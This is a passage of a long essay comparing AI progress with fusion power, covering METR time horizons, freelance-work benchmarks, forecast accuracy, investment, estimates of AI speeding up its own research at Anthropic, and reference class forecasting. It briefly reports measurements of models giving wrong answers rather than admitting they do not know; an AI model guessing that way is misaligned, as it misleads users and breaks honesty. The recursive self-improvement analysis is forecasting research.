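The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It uses the time a task takes a person as a measure of difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t is

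p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where b measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), which for a b of 1 is a quarter as long.

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
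| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives it a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The last row is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. For most of the period since 2019, it doubled about every seven months. METR has changed its set of tasks twice, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

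On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent succeeds half the time on every two-hour task.

The exact horizons are uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March it corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated some recent results by up to a quarter. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer tasks. In the title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

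The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

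In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a different problem when he used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are a factor of ten. This makes progress up to about 2024 look less impressive, but it can't account for the gains since then, which came on longer tasks.

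### The same agents on real work

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR compares its human testers to new hires with no knowledge of the project. The first criticism in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic.

Data from inside the AI companies suggest that this matters a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how well the company's own agents do research work. According to Udinmwen, they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models). The 46 percent success rate implies a 50 percent horizon of roughly two to four hours, whereas the best models reach about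 forty hours on METR's tasks. METR's figures were in that lower range in the second half of 2025, so on this comparison, agents' performance on real research work is about a year behind their performance on the benchmark.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the skeptical case from the same data, using an 80 percent success rate. He estimates METR-style horizons from models' benchmark scores and finds them 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

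A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If real-work horizons are growing as fast as METR's, forecasts based on METR's chart only need to move a year or two later. Naam thinks real-work horizons are growing far more slowly. In OpenAI's data from June to October, the real-work horizon lengthened much less than the benchmark trend predicts, and if that continues, the gap will widen every year.

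Four months at one company is too short to settle this. The 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to bad tasks, and one objection Naam says he has received is that some tasks are impossible. If no one can do 15 percent of the jobs that employees assign, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so improvements in its ability would barely show. Still, this is the best evidence that AI's headline measure leaves out important parts of the work, as fusion's did.

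### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) avoids some of these problems because people judge the results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

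In October 2025 the best agent managed this for 2.5 percent of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, and that two models released weeks earlier reached about 21 percent. The success rate rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only on tasks a computer can score.

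The index still leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or being part of a team. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the one that scored 41.3 percent on the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. Suppose a person charges H for a job. A client could first pay a for an AI attempt and c to check it, and hire the person only if the attempt fails. If the chance of success is p, the expected cost is a + c + (1 − p)H, which is less than H when

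a + c < pH.

With an AI success rate p of 0.413 and a human cost H of $630, the AI route is cheaper whenever the attempt and the check together cost less than about $260. When p was 0.025, the limit was $16. Fusion competes with solar modules that get cheaper every year, but AI competes mainly with human labor, and wages rarely fall. The hard part for AI is keeping c, the combined cost of the attempt and the check, low enough. Checking a picture or a short program takes minutes, but checking legal advice or a bridge design may cost nearly as much as doing the work again.

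### Forecasts for 2025, scored

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Epoch AI published the results, and the table compares the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
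| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

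The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. The forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Fusion optimists, by contrast, have usually set even their near-term dates too early.

Revenue surprised forecasters most, partly because the survey's starting figure was months out of date. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion to at most $19 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models get more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. Revenue is the strongest evidence against his claim about usefulness.

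Accurate benchmark forecasts would not show that human-level AI is on track for the forecasters' median date of 2030, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading would suggest this. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark results just as accurately as people who expected it sooner. The two groups mostly disagree about how much benchmarks matter, and one more year of benchmark results can't settle that.

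AI companies have also met at least one dated goal. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had one. The slip rate is zero, but OpenAI chose the definition, as Helion did with "initial operations". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled person a few days. This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's finding two months later that agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test.

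### Slow adoption, or something more like fusion?

AI has improved much more on tests than it has changed the economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

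A bottleneck could explain most of this. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work of releasing a program, and design, review, testing and approval are the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 percent of what it was, and releases rise by 30 percent. Similarly, the first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but as Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, when owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Slow adoption of this kind is ordinary. The flat downloads are more worrying for AI's supporters, because they suggest that some of the extra software isn't worth much to anyone.

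Hinton's forecast about radiologists also fits this pattern. In 2016 Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. He was much closer about the scans than about the job. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists who used AI found at least as many breast cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result.

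Guessing is a defect in the technology itself. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, asks them difficult factual questions and, among those they don't answer correctly, measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know. The rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11 and 4 percent for two of Google's Gemini 4 models (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). This wide range suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models. Every fusion reactor that burns deuterium and tritium has to deal with damaging neutrons, whereas some AI developers have already reduced guessing to a low level. Guessing still makes extra work for users, who have to check the answers.

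AI progress most resembles fusion's in work that requires judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If such work is a large part of what human-level AI would have to do, time horizons could keep doubling for years while the expected arrival date keeps moving back.

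AI differs from fusion in two ways. Fusion plants earn nothing until every part works, while AI that lacks judgment already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. AI's judgment is also improving. A year ago, METR rated the best evaluation designs from AI models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two ratings on a rough scale are not enough to show how fast judgment is improving.

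### Will the money last?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion combined on buildings and equipment in 2026, based on the plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Private fusion companies have raised roughly $13 billion in their entire history, less than the four companies would spend in a week at the $740 billion rate.

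AI will have broken the pattern if its funding survives a major setback, which it has failed to do before. Britain and the United States cut their support sharply in the 1970s after early promises were not fulfilled, and another boom collapsed in the late 1980s. There has been no comparable disappointment since 2012, so it isn't known whether current funding would survive one.

A downturn may have begun in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Chip makers lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. Yet during the same period Anthropic raised about $81 billion by going public,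 six times what private fusion companies have raised in total (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

A fall in share prices is poor evidence about a technology. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing. But a long slump could indirectly delay human-level AI, as budget cuts delayed fusion, because AI progress depends on computing budgets that grow several-fold every few years.

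### Scoring AI on the seven tests

The table scores AI on the same tests as the other technologies, once as it stood in 1970 and once as it stands now.

| Test | AI in 1970 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished versions sell | No | Yes |
| Trials are cheap and quick | No | Partly |
| Units are small and suit mass production | No | Yes |
| Costs fall steadily | Yes | Yes |
| Funding survives setbacks | No | Undecided |
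| Nothing cheaper does the job | No | Partly |
| Law and infrastructure permit use | Partly | Partly |
| Score, leaving out undecided | 1.5 of 7 | 4.5 of 6 |

AI in 1970 scores the same as flying cars, and a skeptic who compared the two at the time would have had a good case. Today AI scores the same as powered flight did before it arrived. It clearly passes on early sales, mass production and falling cost, and it fails none of the tests. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and factories make the chips it runs on in huge numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of one type in the third quarter of 2026. AI scores "partly" on law because most office work needs no permission but medicine and driving do, and "partly" on infrastructure because data centers need a great deal of power.

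These marks are as rough as the earlier ones, and anyone grading 1970 today knows what happened over the next forty years. The marks also apply to the AI that companies sell today. For human-level AI, the weakest mark is for trials, because much of what remains is work that nobody can check quickly. If a company has to wait two years to learn whether an AI system chose a good research direction, it gets only five results in a decade. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

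## Could an intelligence explosion keep receding after useful AI has arrived?

Enthusiasts promised both useful AI and the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. A skeptic can accept that AI sells well, gets cheaper and proves theorems, but reply that the explosion keeps receding. Nuclear fission has a similar history. Power stations opened in the 1950s, but the electricity "too cheap to meter" that Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, foresaw in 1954 never came.

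### Slow boats and slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. Organizations change slowly, and developers learn much of what they need to know only by seeing a product used, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument is therefore more about how an intelligence explosion would affect the world than about whether one will happen.

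George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, once expected an intelligence explosion but changed his mind after trying to make hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he complains of suppliers who send the wrong part and chips that warp in the oven. He argues that faster thinking wouldn't help much, because cheap shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, even with people barely involved.

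In *AI will not "launch" again* (2026), Joanna Bryson, who studies AI policy, denies that there will be any moment of takeoff. She suggests that superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years people have had writing, and she thinks the urgent problems, such as inequality, are problems of governance. By her definition, an intelligence explosion can't recede because it began long ago, but Good described a different event.

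None of these arguments rules out AI speeding up AI research. The delays Hotz describes apply to making more chips, but a company can also improve the software on chips it already owns. His objection still has some force, because the supply of chips limits how many ideas researchers can test.

### When would AI research ignite?

A plasma ignites when the heat from its own reactions replaces all the heat it loses. The equivalent measure for AI is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time researchers double their cumulative effort. Efficiency doubles when training a model of the same ability takes half as much computing.

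Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each year. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, done at twice the speed, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
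| 0.5 | 100% longer | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. With r above 1, efficiency mathematically becomes infinite in a finite time, though in reality it would reach some physical limit first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

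Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used values from 0.4 to 3.6, centered on 1.2, in a 2025 model of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1. But other estimates they cite for efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training large models, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. If research effort still triples every year, those figures give an r of 0.8 and 2.1.

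An r above 1 sustains the loop only if doubling software efficiency doubles the research done. People still do part of the work, so Cunningham's team also estimates how much a better model helps. By their estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Based on engineers' reports, each point makes research about 9 percent more productive, so 4.5 points make it about 50 percent more productive. The loop needs a 100 percent gain to sustain itself, or about 15 percent per point.

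The loop therefore has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this figure is rough, and they think it is rising. If r were 2.1, the requirement would drop to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

Call the loop's strength k. Even when k is below 1, feedback speeds up progress, because each gain helps produce another that is k times as large. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals

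1 / (1 − k)

times what people would have achieved alone. A k of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. At 1 there is no finite total.

The same formula gives the total heating of a plasma as a multiple of the heating from outside. In this case, k is the share of the lost heat that fusion replaces, which for deuterium and tritium is Q/(Q + 5). JET's record Q of 0.63 gives a k of 0.11, and a k of 0.6 would require a Q of 7.5.

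An intelligence explosion could therefore keep receding while AI progress gets faster every year. If k rose gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 and stopped there, progress would go from twice to ten times its old pace without runaway growth, though many people would probably call that an explosion anyway.

Unlike progress toward fusion, progress toward an intelligence explosion is hard to measure directly. Physicists can measure the energy that goes into a plasma and the energy that fusion releases. To measure k directly, a company would have to hold its staff and chips constant and see whether progress still sped up, but AI companies add to both every year. They also don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, so outsiders have to infer k from surveys and benchmark trends.

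Weak feedback is also much more useful in AI than in fusion. JET's plasma heated itself a little but generated no electricity, while an AI company benefits from any help its models give its researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

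On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

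Much of the case that AI R&D is accelerating rests on models the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz finds that view untenable once the internal models are included. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so not everyone in the field already expected the result.

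Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The redacted evidence may be stronger than what is public, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it.

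### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall AI progress implies a much bigger increase in how fast researchers work. Suppose better software accounts for half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half. Software then has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labor and experiments matter equally, getting three times the results from the same chips takes nine times the labor. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

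The match is weak support because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Counting code avoids that problem, but the count is hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, who works at METR, points out that if the rest of an engineer's job were a strict bottleneck, engineers who used to spend half their time on it could at most double their output, however fast they coded. So either the bottleneck is not that strict, or engineers now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Others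 at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better method, a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two models. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. That is a large gain from replacing one AI model with another, though it comes from a single task with an easily measured result.

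### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning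 threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra thinks METR's results show that the company had already crossed the threshold.

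The company's statement is partly a forecast, so it doesn't count as a second measurement alongside METR's. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because faster progress appeals to investors but false statements in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI could write code very quickly and still add little to research if it tested the wrong ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip.

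Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems under the same conditions. At least two experts worked on each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

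This efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models now reach good answers much sooner, but an intelligence explosion would eventually need better answers too.

The best evidence for missing breakthroughs also comes from this test. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used known methods or combined them, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found no new components either. But the human experts' submissions also contained no inventions, so the test shows no human advantage at inventing. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

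Every problem in TasteVal comes with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few problems, this could be chance.

TasteVal also gives models the problem to solve, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time.

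If AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, every hour of computing will produce more progress, which strengthens the feedback loop. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the model from Cunningham's team and found that the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range, provided AI runs all the research. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Experiments probably take more than that today, since by one estimate OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for them in 2024.

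### Ignition or a growth spurt?

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing needed falls only to 55 percent, and it can't fall below 50 percent without progress on the other process. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

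One spurt of this size couldn't explain METR's result. If software efficiency normally triples in a year and is now improving three times as fast, it rises 27-fold, nine times the usual gain. Several spurts at once might produce that, and progress would slow again when they ran out.

Cotra takes the opposite view, that acceleration could compound because faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. She calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That requires k to be above 1 already or to rise above 1 soon.

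The evidence so far fits a k below 1. Cotra estimates that software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which implies a k of 0.60 to 0.67 by the formula above. Tom Cunningham's team got 0.6 from engineers' reports. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Cotra and Cunningham both work at METR. The formula also assumes that the pace of progress has settled, so k could be higher if Anthropic's progress is still speeding up. Feedback has probably begun, but it is probably still too weak to sustain itself.

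The next year or two should help settle this. The skeptics' case would be much weaker if progress kept speeding up while the supply of chips grew more slowly. A slump in AI investment could test this, because it would limit computing and hiring while the models kept improving. Their case would also be weaker if the quality of final results in TasteVal began to rise as fast as efficiency has, or if models started inventing methods that human researchers then adopted.

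People who expect an explosion should become less confident if AI does most of the research at the leading companies by the end of 2027 and progress is still only twice as fast as in 2024. That would mean other bottlenecks were limiting progress despite the extra help. They should also become less confident if progress slows in step with the supply of chips, or if gains stay limited to tasks a computer can score.

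Narayanan, Kapoor and Hotz could be right even if AI research does begin to accelerate itself, because software could improve a thousandfold while factories and hospitals changed at their usual speed. Evidence against them would have to come from outside the AI companies, such as new drugs reaching patients or new chip factories opening in a fraction of the time they take now.

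## How much can a reference class tell us about AI?

Much of the evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up is redacted or disputed. The fusion comparison avoids this problem by basing its forecast for AI on the history of other technologies alone. Planners use a formal version of this method, called reference class forecasting, which works well for railways. It is much harder to apply to AI, mainly because people can't agree on which reference class to use.

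### From a school curriculum to the Edinburgh tram

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations of the method in 1979. Kahneman illustrated it with a mistake of his own. He was on a team writing a high school curriculum in Israel, and the members each wrote down a guess of how long the work would take, ranging from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

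The first guesses were an inside view, based on the plan and its obstacles. The expert's second answer was an outside view, based on the results of similar projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps for taking the outside view. A forecaster chooses a class of similar completed projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution.

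Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, found that, on average, railways cost 45 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34 percent, and roads 20 percent. These errors had not shrunk in 70 years, so planners could correct for them. A planner should add 40 percent to a railway's estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

The first recorded use was in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected to spend £255 million and had added 25 percent for surprises and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Flyvbjerg's percentages implied a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The city later combined parts of this line with another and set a budget of £545 million. The route that opened in 2014 was shorter than planned and cost £776 million, 42 percent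 over budget.

Several governments now use the method. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) quotes Kahneman as calling it "the single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate, though the same words appear in Flyvbjerg's paper, published five years before the book the study cites.

Railways and roads suit the method because there are many of them and they are alike. Flyvbjerg had data on 172 finished roads. Engineers had built them with familiar techniques, everyone agreed on what counted as finished, and each road had a budget written in advance. The causes of error were similar too. Some planners were honestly optimistic, and others understated costs to win funding. A correction based on past results works for both, so the forecaster doesn't need to tell them apart.

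Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes with no historical precedent. Both problems apply to human-level AI. The method suits ITER's construction schedule much better than the arrival of fusion power, because many megaprojects have been finished but no fusion power plant has.

### One case, many classes

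An insurer estimating the chance that a man will live to 80 can count him among men, smokers or marathon runners, and will get a different answer each time. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes: "An individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes".

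Many philosophers think the reference class problem affects only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. So a skeptic can't escape the problem by calling a forecast a personal opinion.

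For human-level AI, the choice of class changes the answer completely.

| Class | Record | Suggestion for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power and flying cars | Neither is in ordinary use | Late, if it comes at all |
| Computing and communication | About 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts were correct | Roughly on time |
| Inventions such as powered flight | Arrived 48 years before the date Wilbur Wright gave in 1901 | Possibly much sooner than experts expect |

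There is a fair argument for putting AI in each class. AI has a long record of missed dates, it runs on computers, and its researchers, like the Wrights, rely more on trial and error than on theory. The first class is the weakest statistically, because two cases are too few to give a distribution, especially when they failed in different ways.

A narrower class doesn't help. The first step in Flyvbjerg's method is to find a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that its members are comparable. Each criterion that selects for similarity to AI also excludes some past technologies, and the class that fits perfectly contains only AI, whose outcome is not yet known.

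Some philosophers are less troubled by this. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, and relates it to the idea that the right scientific categories depend on a person's goals. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which classes predict well, but someone forecasting human-level AI can't check this way because it will arrive at most once.

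### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that the forecaster had called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky objected that people who already have an answer in mind will choose the reference class that supports it. He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's curriculum because the class was obvious, but he wrote that there is no outside view for the arrival of AI.

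Hanson (2005), in a reply also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them. The early history of AI supports him. Herbert Simon and his colleagues knew their programs better than anyone, yet they expected human-level machines decades too soon. Someone who knew nothing about AI except that ambitious research usually takes generations would have made a better forecast.

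In 2008 Hanson proposed his own reference class in *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted perhaps four times in the history of life when growth suddenly became much faster. The table gives his figures, as Yudkowsky later quoted them, and the speedup they imply.

| Era | Began | Doubling time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million years ago | 230,000 years | 148-fold |
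| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267-fold |
| Industry | about 1730 | 15 years (58 at first) | 57-fold |

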